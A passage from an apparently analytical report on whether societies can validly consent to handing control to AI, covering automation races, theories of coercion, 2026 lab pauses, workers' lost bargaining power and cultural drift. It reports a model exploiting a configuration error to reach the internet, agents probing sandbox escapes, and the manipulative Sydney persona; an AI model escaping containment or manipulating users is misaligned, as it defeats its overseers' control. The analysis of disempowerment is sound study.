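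If the 4 drops to 2.5, perhaps because customers dislike dealing with machines or the systems make expensive mistakes, neither firm has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. A firm whose rival keeps humans in charge gets 3 by doing the same and only 2.5 by automating. But neither has a reason to abandon mutual automation either, since a firm that went back to humans while its rival stayed automated would fall from 2 to 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

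What happens in a stag hunt depends on trust. Let p be the probability, in Ash's view, that Birch will hold back. Ash can then expect:

- from keeping humans in charge: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- from automating: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Holding back is the better choice only if p, the probability that the rival holds back, is more than two-thirds. A firm that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back does better by automating, even though both firms would prefer that neither did. The threshold rises with the reward for automating alone. It is one-half if that reward is 2, and once the reward reaches 3, holding back is not the better choice even if the rival is certain to hold back. As AI systems improve, the reward probably grows, so two firms could start in a stag hunt and end in a prisoner's dilemma.

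Restraint can survive a prisoner's dilemma if the firms play it again every year. Suppose each firm holds back until the other automates, and then automates for good. A firm that automates first gains one point that year and loses one point in every later year, so it should hold back if it values next year at least half as much as this one. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and can still retaliate, which a bankrupt firm cannot do.

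The numbers include only what the owners get. Two bakeries that undercut each other are also in a prisoner's dilemma, and competition law stops them from escaping it by fixing prices, because their customers gain from the rivalry. So lower profits for the racers are not enough to make a race to automate wrong. The more serious loss would be to people outside the game, such as citizens whose institutions no longer answer to anyone they can vote out.

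### Does coercion need a coercer?

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought coercion required a coercer. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he defined it as controlling another person's circumstances so that they have to serve the coercer's ends instead of their own. On this view, someone who takes a badly paid job because they are hungry is not coerced, even if only one employer will hire them. Hayek made an exception for cases where someone controls a thing others cannot live without, such as the only spring in a desert. The libertarian Murray Rothbard thought even this definition was too broad. In a critique published by Mises Daily, he objected that it put nagging in the same category as physical violence, although people are free to leave a spouse who nags.

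Nozick's view of wages follows from his use of a moral baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) quotes a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in which Nozick says that a worker who must take a job or starve still works voluntarily if everyone whose choices narrowed his options acted voluntarily and within their rights. Birch has a right to buy software, so by Nozick's test Ash automates voluntarily, however bad its alternative is.

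The classic reply came from the American legal scholar Robert Hale. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he argued that the law of property coerces people into factory work. Property law forbids everyone except the owner to use a thing, even peacefully. A man without money must eat, but the law forbids him to take any of the food that exists, farm any land that someone owns, or use anyone's machines. The owners will lift these prohibitions only if he pays, and he can normally get money only by working for one of them.

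Hale thought the coercion ran in both directions. Customers can withhold money and workers can withhold labour, and an employer who raises wages for fear of losing staff is yielding to their will just as they yield to his. Workers would have much less to withhold if AI could do their work. Hale did not think this condemned the wage system. He wrote that to call an act coercive "is not by any means to condemn it", and that some coercive restriction of individuals is unavoidable.

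Hale's argument usefully corrects the idea that nobody set the payoffs in the table. They depend on laws about bankruptcy, on directors' duties to shareholders, and on competition rules that may forbid Ash and Birch to agree on restraint. A legislature could change any of these. But Hale's concept of coercion is too broad to distinguish a worrying handover from an ordinary purchase, since by his account a person who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is also coerced. Its breadth may help explain its popularity with opposing camps. According to the Bleeding Heart Libertarian blog's *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives both now quote Hale against capitalism.

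### Islands, locked rooms and clinical trials

Zimmerman wanted a narrower test that still did not depend on rights. He counts an offer as coercive if a much better alternative is feasible and the person making the offer prevents the recipient from having it. In his example, an employer's offer to a stranded islander is coercive only if the employer is also keeping him on the island, however desperate the islander is.

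This gets harder to apply when many employers compete. If one employer withdrew his offer, the worker would be no better off, because the next employer would offer the same wage, but the worker might be much better off if the practice of offering that wage disappeared. Zimmerman therefore says that an offer in a competitive market can be coercive only in comparison with a world without the practice, and only if employers block a feasible alternative, for example by breaking unions or lobbying against them. He describes a group in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy the steelworks that a conglomerate was about to close. A study had found the business viable, but nobody would lend them the money. Zimmerman leaves open whether the lenders were preventing an alternative or merely declining to help.

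In the game, the better alternative is for both firms to keep humans in charge. If they miss it only because they do not trust each other, nobody has prevented it, so on Zimmerman's test nobody has coerced them. The answer could change if the AI vendors lobbied against a law that would let the firms make a binding agreement.

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that workers are individually free to leave wage labour but collectively unfree. He accepted that some can escape, for instance by opening a shop. According to lecture notes from NYU, he compared workers to ten people whom a jailer has locked in a room with one key, which only one person can use to get out. Any one of them is free to leave if the others do not try, but at least nine must remain.

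A law firm could similarly survive by advertising that humans make all its decisions. That would not show that every law firm could do the same, because few clients may be willing to pay extra. So a few holdouts do not prove that automation is optional. But Cohen's room has a jailer who locked the door. Without him, the analogy shows that the group cannot all get out, but not whether anyone is coercing them.

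In *Structural Coercion and the Power of Social and Economic Context*, the sociologist Jill Fisher (2013) used "structural coercion" for the way that social and economic conditions push people into enrolling in medical research. This report uses the term more broadly, for pressure that leaves no acceptable alternative but comes from circumstances or institutions rather than one agent's threat. *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* traces the idea to Paul Farmer's work on "structural violence", the ways social arrangements injure people, and gives the example of patients who join a trial because they have no other way to get treatment.

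The researcher in such a trial may be relieving the pressure. In a passage quoted in Kingori's *The 'empty choice'*, Fisher notes that people may turn to research to protect themselves from structural violence. Her concept of structural coercion concerns who signs up, and does not imply that they misunderstand what they are signing or that the researcher has wronged them. If nearly all the volunteers in a trial are poor and uninsured, something is wrong, even if each consent form is valid. The concept is therefore better suited to judging a pattern of decisions than to cancelling any one of them.

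### Garnett's two senses of coercion

Part of this dispute comes from using "coercion" in two senses. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, argues that the word sometimes names a wrong that one person does to another and sometimes a bad condition that a person is in.

A pharmacist in a public service commits the wrong of coercion by demanding $50 for medicine that the customer has a right to get free, but a private pharmacist who charges a reasonable $50 does not. Garnett agrees with Wertheimer that coercion in this sense depends on rights, and this sense normally determines whether an agreement is binding.

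Garnett calls the bad condition subjection to a foreign will. It has three parts. First, a person acts because she believes she has no other way to avoid something unbearable. Second, someone else has deliberately brought about her action by making that belief true, or by making her hold it when it is false. Third, that other person's reason for wanting her to act differs from her own reason for acting. I subject you to my will if I sabotage a bridge to make you take another road, but not if I warn you that the bridge is unsafe and you change your route.

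Suppose a starving man sells a kidney for $1,000 to a buyer who did nothing to make him poor. The buyer has not proposed to violate his rights, so the sale is not coerced in the first sense. But the man is coerced in the second sense, because selling is his only way to eat and the sale serves a purpose that is not his own. This is true even if the sale leaves him better off overall. Garnett says the same of a worker who must accept a dangerous, badly paid job or starve. Defenders of capitalism can be right that the employer has done no wrong while socialists are also right that the worker's life is going badly in this specific way.

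This convincingly explains why the two sides talk past each other, but it does not make every kind of pressure coercion. Both of Garnett's senses require another person's will. He treats a hard choice that no one engineered as bad in a different way, because life generally goes better when circumstances do not push us down one path. He also describes a violent husband who does not intend to control his wife but whose rages leave her no choice except to please him. Garnett says that she is subject to her husband's will and that this broader idea helps us understand structural oppression, but he prefers to reserve "coercion" for deliberate cases.

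### Firms, workers and states

In the two-firm game, Birch doesn't want Ash to automate, because whatever Birch does, it earns two points more if Ash keeps humans in charge. When Ash automates in response, it acts against Birch's will, so Birch cannot be coercing it in either of Garnett's senses. Birch has unintentionally caused a hard choice for Ash's managers, but their decision to automate is valid, and the supplier can hold them to the contract.

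The supplier is in a different position, because it does want both firms to automate. If it truthfully tells Ash that Birch is about to sign, it is like the person who warns about the bridge. If it lies about Birch's plans, it deceives Ash. It might also give Birch a large discount to frighten Ash into signing. If Ash would otherwise go bankrupt, its managers are then subject to the supplier's will, even though a discount is probably not a wrong. So when someone claims that "the market" forced a company to automate, we should ask who sold the automation and how.

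Some employers have deliberately pushed automation. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told managers that before asking for more staff they had to show why AI could not do the work. He also made the use of AI part of performance reviews. Later that year Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that he had dismissed engineers who had not started using AI coding tools and had no good reason. These mandates are threats by identifiable people. Most employment contracts let an employer choose the tools, so the threats are probably not wrongful. They could still subject a worker to her employer's will if losing the job would ruin her.

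Her position improves if another employer would take her on acceptable terms. Garnett accepts that with two such offers she is subject to neither employer's will. But if every employer imposes the same rule, she can refuse any one of them but cannot refuse AI. Garnett would then call her coerced only if employers as a class can have something like a will of their own, which is doubtful. Fisher's concept fits better, because the employers together have left her without a choice even though no single employer has.

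The adoption figures suggest that this is not yet the usual situation. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in the autumn of 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. The Bureau then widened the question, and *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months on the new wording. Most American firms therefore still operate without AI. However, the survey is a weak measure of pressure, because it counts a corner shop and a bank equally, and firms may adopt AI because it works well. Using an AI tool may also involve no loss of human control.

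Competitive pressure can be harder to resist between states. The imaginary parliament allowed air defences to fire without an officer because of a hostile neighbour. That neighbour would surely have preferred the defences to stay slow so, like Birch, it was not trying to make its rival automate. A state would be trying to do so if it threatened to cut off another's supply of computer chips unless the other put a particular company's AI in charge of its ports. Under Wertheimer's test, whether that threat was coercive would depend on whether the first state owed the other the chips.

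Even without coercion, a firm's choice in the prisoner's dilemma shows very little about what it wants. Ash and Birch both choose to automate, though both prefer the outcome in which neither does. If a thousand firms did the same, their contracts would all be valid but would not show that the firms wanted an economy run by AI. Competition would have led them to sign whatever the merits of such an economy, so their agreement is manufactured in the sense used here.

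### The pauses of 2026

AI developers often cite competitive pressure to explain their own speed, and their conduct in 2026 is the best available test of that explanation. Until that year, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

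A company that pledges unconditionally to pause is promising to accept 1 point if its rival keeps going, so it has a good reason to withdraw the pledge if it believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. But a company that simply wanted to keep going would give the same explanation, and outsiders cannot see its payoffs to tell the difference. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for coordinated slowing, which is what one would expect from people who think slowing down alone is too risky for any company.

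Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in a September essay. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026), he wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked growth in capabilities, and thought governments might have to exempt such agreements from parts of antitrust law. In game terms, he was asking the state to let the players make a binding agreement. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement between the major companies a rare moment but noted other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

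Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training restarted on October 1 without internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The company announced the restart on October 23. The pause was short, and OpenAI would have had reason to deal with the incident even without competitors.

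Anthropic's decision is more informative. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, says no specific incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, the company makes as much progress in six weeks as it made in about twelve weeks the previous year.

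Anthropic did not make its delay conditional on other companies delaying too. It announced the delay eleven days after listing its shares on the stock market, when one might expect investors to be least patient, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's price may reflect other news. Still, a company that can stop for six weeks without being punished for it has an acceptable alternative to racing, at least for that long.

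UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued inside Anthropic during the delay and would make up for part of the lost time. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

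He also believes that restraint can benefit the company that shows it. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, restraint helps attract talented staff, which lowers the gain from racing alone, just as the change from 4 to 2.5 does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic can set an example only by staying near the front, which also encourages others to race.

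The game the developers are playing probably depends on the length of the delay. If it lasts a few weeks, competition between the leading American companies looks more like the stag hunt, since each has stopped without visible ruin and each says it would prefer everyone to slow down. A year's delay looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so a year's pause would use it up, and nobody could be confident that Chinese developers would stop too.

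If that is right, competition gives a developer a much better excuse for refusing to stop for a year than for skipping six weeks of safety work. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would hurt the company's competitive position more than the first six weeks did, because it would already have lost part of its lead.

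## What bargaining power is left when human labour is no longer needed?

When Ash and Birch both automate, their owners still get something. Their former workers may get much less, and they also lose the strike as a way of objecting, since it does nothing to a firm that doesn't need them.

### What states get from their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could lose influence over their governments in the same way, once the state no longer needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even dictatorships may respond to the need for educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in schooling and the rule of law helped to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

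Soldiers and police officers come from the population they control, so a government that mistreats too many people risks a mutiny or a police force that stands aside during a revolt. Officials and judges also use discretion in applying the rules. Automated forces and courts would remove these checks, and AI surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it began.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, put the point more bluntly in an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks liberal democracy spread less through moral progress than through competition, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies. If machines could do the work and fight the wars, the same competition would favour governments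 that spent less on their citizens and gave them less freedom.

Duvenaud expects people without jobs to turn to activism, since demanding a larger share of what AI produces would be the only way they had left to press their interests. Wiblin saw a tension, because people with free time and AI assistants could cause more trouble than ever. Duvenaud answered that this is why governments would crack down. A state can tolerate road blockades while most people have jobs, but not if 30% or 40% of the population could join in all day. It would also no longer need to let people move freely to get to work.

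His answer depends on which jobs AI replaces first. If AI replaced office workers long before it replaced the police, the government would face a large, angry and idle population with only human officers to control it, and citizens might briefly have more power than they do now. The crackdown he fears becomes much easier once the state has automated its security forces too.

### Oil states

Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens, are a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their essay about AI *The Intelligence Curse* after the "resource curse" that supposedly afflicts such countries.

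The evidence for a political resource curse is mixed. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 states and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and kept more of the profits. Thad Dunning has argued that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries, because a state that can pay for public services with oil has less need to tax the rich, who then have less to fear from poor voters.

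Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained one. This is encouraging for today's democracies, because it suggests that a country with strong institutions may well keep them when a new source of income arrives. But Norway's government still taxes wages and still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, and every oil state has needed human police officers. Oil replaces some of the money that citizens provide, whereas the AI systems in the scenario would replace nearly everything they provide, and no country's institutions have faced that.

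### Dividing 100

A simple model shows how much workers' bargaining power depends on being needed. Suppose the owners of a business and its workers can produce 100 together. Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. Following John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, economists often assume that each side gets its outside option plus half of the gain from cooperating.

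| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output if they cooperate | 100 | 100 |
| Owners' outside option | 40 | 95 |
| Workers' outside option | 10 | 2 |
| Gain from cooperating | 50 | 3 |
| Owners receive | 65 | 96.5 |
| Workers receive | 35 | 3.5 |

Before automation, the workers get 10 + ½(100 − 40 − 10) = 35. Afterwards they get 2 + ½(100 − 95 − 2) = 3.5. Of the 31.5 they lose, 27.5 comes from the rise in the owners' outside option and 4 from the fall in their own. The workers could therefore lose most of their income because the owners had found a substitute, even if they were as skilled as before.

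The equal split is only an assumption, but changing it would not help the workers much. A strong union that captured the whole gain from cooperating would raise their income to 60 before automation, but could get them no more than 5 afterwards.

The workers could still be better off in absolute terms. If automation also made every figure in the right-hand column twenty times larger, they would receive 70, twice what they had before. This is close to the world Barnett finds acceptable. But if the workers refused to cooperate, the owners would lose only 30 of their 1,930, or about 1.6%, compared with 25 of their 65, or about 38%, before automation.

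This matters for consent when the owners want something besides labour. Suppose the workers have seats on the company's board, and the owners would gain 5 by giving those seats to an AI system. Before automation, the workers can refuse to work unless they keep the seats. The owners would then get 65 by agreeing, or 45 by running the business without the workers and with the AI on the board, so they agree. After automation, the owners would get 96.5 by agreeing and 100 by running the business without the workers, so they give the seats to the AI.

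Workers who understood this would probably sign away the seats for any income above 2. They would sign whether the AI was an excellent director or a poor one, so their signatures are almost no evidence of which it is. Refusing would not have kept it off the board either. Like the automating firms' contracts, theirs may be valid without showing that they wanted an economy run by AI.

People have leverage besides their work, including the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes giving AI agents a form of corporate identity, replies to worries about disempowerment that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In the bargaining model, voters could pass a law requiring human directors, which would lower what the owners could make without the workers' agreement. This reply is good as long as governments carry out what voters decide. Duvenaud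 expects candidates to promise to keep humans in charge and then fail, because competition with other countries would leave them no workable policy.

Another source of bargaining power is the ability to leave. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models AI systems so strong that trying to punish them is never worthwhile. If humans can move from one system's territory to another's, the systems compete by offering to take less from them. Humans flee when staying would leave them no better off in each period than living elsewhere. If they cannot flee, they have no choices left. Even then, a patient system would take only part of what people produce, since people who lose everything have less reason to produce more. However, that restraint protects people only while they produce something the system wants, and under full automation they no longer would.

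### Living like a retiree

Barnett replies that people do not need to sell their labour to live well. Retirees already live on property, dividends and government payments, and they are not generally seen as a conquered class.

The bargaining model supports him up to a point. If the workers together owned half of the business, their total income after automation would be 3.5 + 48.25 = 51.75. That is less than the 67.5 they would have received as workers and half-owners before automation, but far more than 3.5. Americans already pay for much of their spending with money other than wages. Consumer spending made up 67.6% of the economy in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the same quarter, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the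 Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times. National income and output are nearly equal, so at least 18 of the 67.6 points of spending came from sources such as investments, public benefits and borrowing.

Retirees live without selling their labour, but they depend on working people in two ways. Taxes on current workers' pay fund much of what the state gives them, and the judges and officials who protect their savings are humans who expect to retire themselves. If the whole population retired, both kinds of support would have to come from AI systems or from the few people who controlled them. Shares are worth something only if somebody will enforce the owner's rights, and whether the law would still protect humans then is a separate question.

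Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution as a warning. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the industrialists, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. A defender of handovers can draw the opposite lesson, since many aristocrats invested in industry and did well, and Britain's royal family still lives in palaces. On this reading, a ruling group lost control of the country but kept its comforts, which is what Barnett predicts for humanity.

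Both readings fit the history, and Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive argument against humans keeping a small income indefinitely. He thinks the danger would come later, when the machine economy had grown so much that land or energy became scarce again. An acre that housed one family might then support millions of digital minds, and the rest of society could come to see the family's use of it as indecent. This is speculative, but it shows why the retirees' position is weak. Someone who lives on dividends can be rich but has nothing to withhold if the company stops paying.

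Government payments have a similar weakness. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of it during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Alaskans could still vote, and the dividend was a major issue in the 2018 election for governor. People who depended entirely on such a payment, in a state that did not need them, would want much stronger protection than an annual budget gives.

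### Taxing AI while people still have leverage

Leading AI developers have proposed ways to share the income. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman's view that governments should tax capital rather than labour and use the money to distribute ownership and wealth directly to citizens. It also quotes Dario Amodei, who expects human work to keep its value in the short term but not in the long run, and thinks a universal basic income would be only a small part of a solution.

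Current tax systems make the problem worse. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models a country that buys its AI from abroad, puts tax at about a third of the cost of employing someone. If an AI system does the job instead, the money becomes profit, which governments tax much more lightly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that payroll taxes generally fund retirement and healthcare, so the money for supporting displaced workers would shrink just as more of them needed it.

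Many of the proposals made in 2026 involve a levy on AI use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, argue for a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually measure and bill their services. At a 10% rate, a company that charged $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud providers, which run the models on their computers, would check the token counts. Each country would tax the AI used there, even if the model ran abroad, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such laws early, before they come to rely on AI for their income and lose their reason to look after citizens.

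The timing argument is convincing because voters can demand much more while the state still needs them. The tax's design is less convincing because it would apply only to final consumers and exempt services that one business sells to another. A bank that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on that use, even though the state would lose the accountants' payroll taxes. Exempting businesses avoids taxing the same output several times, but the tax would then have to raise its money somewhere other than where the jobs disappeared. It is also unclear how to collect the tax from firms that run a model on their own machines.

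A country's options also depend on where the AI's owners live. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, if the owners are American, the United States has to decide how to share the profits among its own people. The money would leave Britain as licence fees, and Britain would have to find a way to claim it before sharing it.

Taxes on AI would replace lost income, but they would not make people's labour needed again. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. A government funded by a token tax would be quite like an oil state. Spreading ownership, as Altman suggests, would reduce that problem somewhat, because to cut people's income a government would have to take shares from millions of them instead of reducing a payment. Settling the rules early, while humans still enforce them, would still help.

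### Pay and jobs in 2026

The American labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is at a record low by some measures. It was reported at 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. A separate official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, stood at 53.0%, the lowest since it began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues' figure of a stable 60% comes from another data set, so it differs from these partly because of how the share is defined.

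AI cannot explain most of the decline, which began in the 1970s. The Wall Street Journal article lists earlier technology, globalisation, the growth of very large companies and weaker unions as causes. The economist Elise Gould, quoted in Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), says the main reason is that workers lack "leverage to bid up their wages". If she is right, workers have been losing bargaining power for decades, and automation would speed up that trend.

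*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, updated August 2026) found no economy-wide displacement in payroll records covering millions of American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs.

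Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. However, the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it appears mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

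Several other studies find little or no effect:

- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.
- Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).
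- Statistics Canada found that monthly hiring rates for workers under 30 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace, as Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports.

The Canadian result is the hardest to explain if AI is to blame, since hiring fell more where AI matters less. But these studies measure different things. A graduate who becomes a waiter because they cannot find work as a programmer is not unemployed, but would still add to the gap in the payroll data.

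Interviews at 58 American companies suggest how workers' bargaining power might shrink without many layoffs. Economists at Anthropic conducted the interviews, and the companies were all Anthropic customers, so they are not a representative group. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), only two companies had eliminated a job outright and dismissed someone, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Workers still had some power, because companies needed their experts to build good AI systems and many experts were unenthusiastic about creating their own replacements.

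Workers who lose jobs exposed to AI seem to have worse outside options than other laid-off workers. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that since 2025 they have taken about a month longer to find work and have been about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The bank inferred AI's role from people's occupations and industries, because the survey it used had no question about it.

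Current conditions are far from those in the right-hand column of the table. American workers still receive about half of national income, not 3.5%, and in September 2026 about 3.4 million of them left their jobs voluntarily, roughly twice as many as employers laid off. People rarely quit in such numbers unless they expect to find other work. The labour share fell by 8.4 points in the 56 years after 1970, and at that average pace it would take about three centuries to reach 3.5%. The scenario requires a sharp break from that trend, caused by AI that can replace people in nearly every kind of work.

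The labour share may not give much warning of such a break. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, because people are still essential for the tasks machines cannot do, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Hiring of young workers could be a better early sign, because a firm that stops training beginners today will still depend on its experienced staff until they retire.

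## Does a handover become legitimate if later generations approve of it?

Workers who lose their bargaining power usually know it, but their grandchildren may not see it as a loss. Suppose that forty years after the twentieth act, the imaginary country asks its citizens whether AI systems should keep the final say over the budget, courts and defence. An eighty-year-old woman who opposed the act votes no. Her twenty-five-year-old granddaughter votes yes, as do nine-tenths of her age group. An AI tutor taught the granddaughter to read, an AI companion comforted her when her parents divorced, and AI systems write or choose most of what she watches. Nobody has threatened her, and she finds her grandmother's attachment to human judges hard to understand.

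Parts of this childhood already exist. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

The granddaughter's vote might show that parliament was entitled to hand over power, that the AI systems are entitled to keep it from now on, or that the handover was a good idea. Each of these could be true without the others.

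### How AI could change culture

Kulveit and colleagues base their account of culture on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how beliefs and customs spread. On this view, ideas compete for followers. Some succeed because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now both kinds have needed human followers to survive.

Once AI systems write and recommend much of what people read, ideas may come to spread because the systems reproduce them easily, whether or not they help anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Users could then get models from other companies to behave like Sydney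 with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because models could imitate it easily.

AI could also make culture change faster. Societies took years to learn to distrust spam and to recognise addiction to social media. People may not have time to learn to resist new messages if AI systems can produce and test them much faster than humans can.

This need not look like decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. People may also welcome the change, since AI offers patience and affection that many cannot get from other humans.

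Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people notice cultural loss less easily than the loss of a job or a vote, because culture shapes the wants they would use to judge it. The granddaughter does not miss human judges, so she has no reason to protest. This is a difficulty, but it would go too far to treat her contentment as a sign that something is wrong. A critic could then dismiss any happy population, and nothing she said could count in favour of her upbringing. Kulveit and colleagues more carefully accept that culture largely determines what people want, and that many past societies would have found modern Western individualism wrong or incomprehensible. But they think we can still compare how cultures affect people's welfare.

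### Why replacement might come to seem comforting

Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) applied the same approach to successionism, the belief that AI should replace humanity. It starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. An engineer may know the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, work on it every day, and think of himself as a good person. Other people are sad that machines may outdo everything they are proud of, or find extinction too frightening to think about. Successionism relieves these feelings by presenting the engineer as a hero and the outcome as good.

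Kulveit thinks people will keep recombining existing ideas until a version of successionism catches on. These ideas include contempt for human weakness, the comparison of AI rights with civil rights, claims that succession is inevitable, and the description of AIs as our children. AI systems can also spread these ideas themselves. Chatbot characters that claim to be conscious tend to win attention and protection from users, but companies train their assistants to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious, which works against this. Kulveit does not know which pressure is stronger.

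As evidence, Kulveit quotes prominent successionists. He does not measure how many people hold the view or why, and he says he thinks it false and dangerous. One commenter objected that it is bad form to explain away opponents' beliefs before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar post about AI safety. The objection is fair, since believing that one is helping to prevent a catastrophe can also make a person feel heroic. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the ideas surrounding AI doom, and agreed that he could have used several examples.

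Explaining why a belief spreads does not show that it is false. But if people would adopt successionism because it is comforting, whatever its merits, a future majority's approval of it would be manufactured consent.

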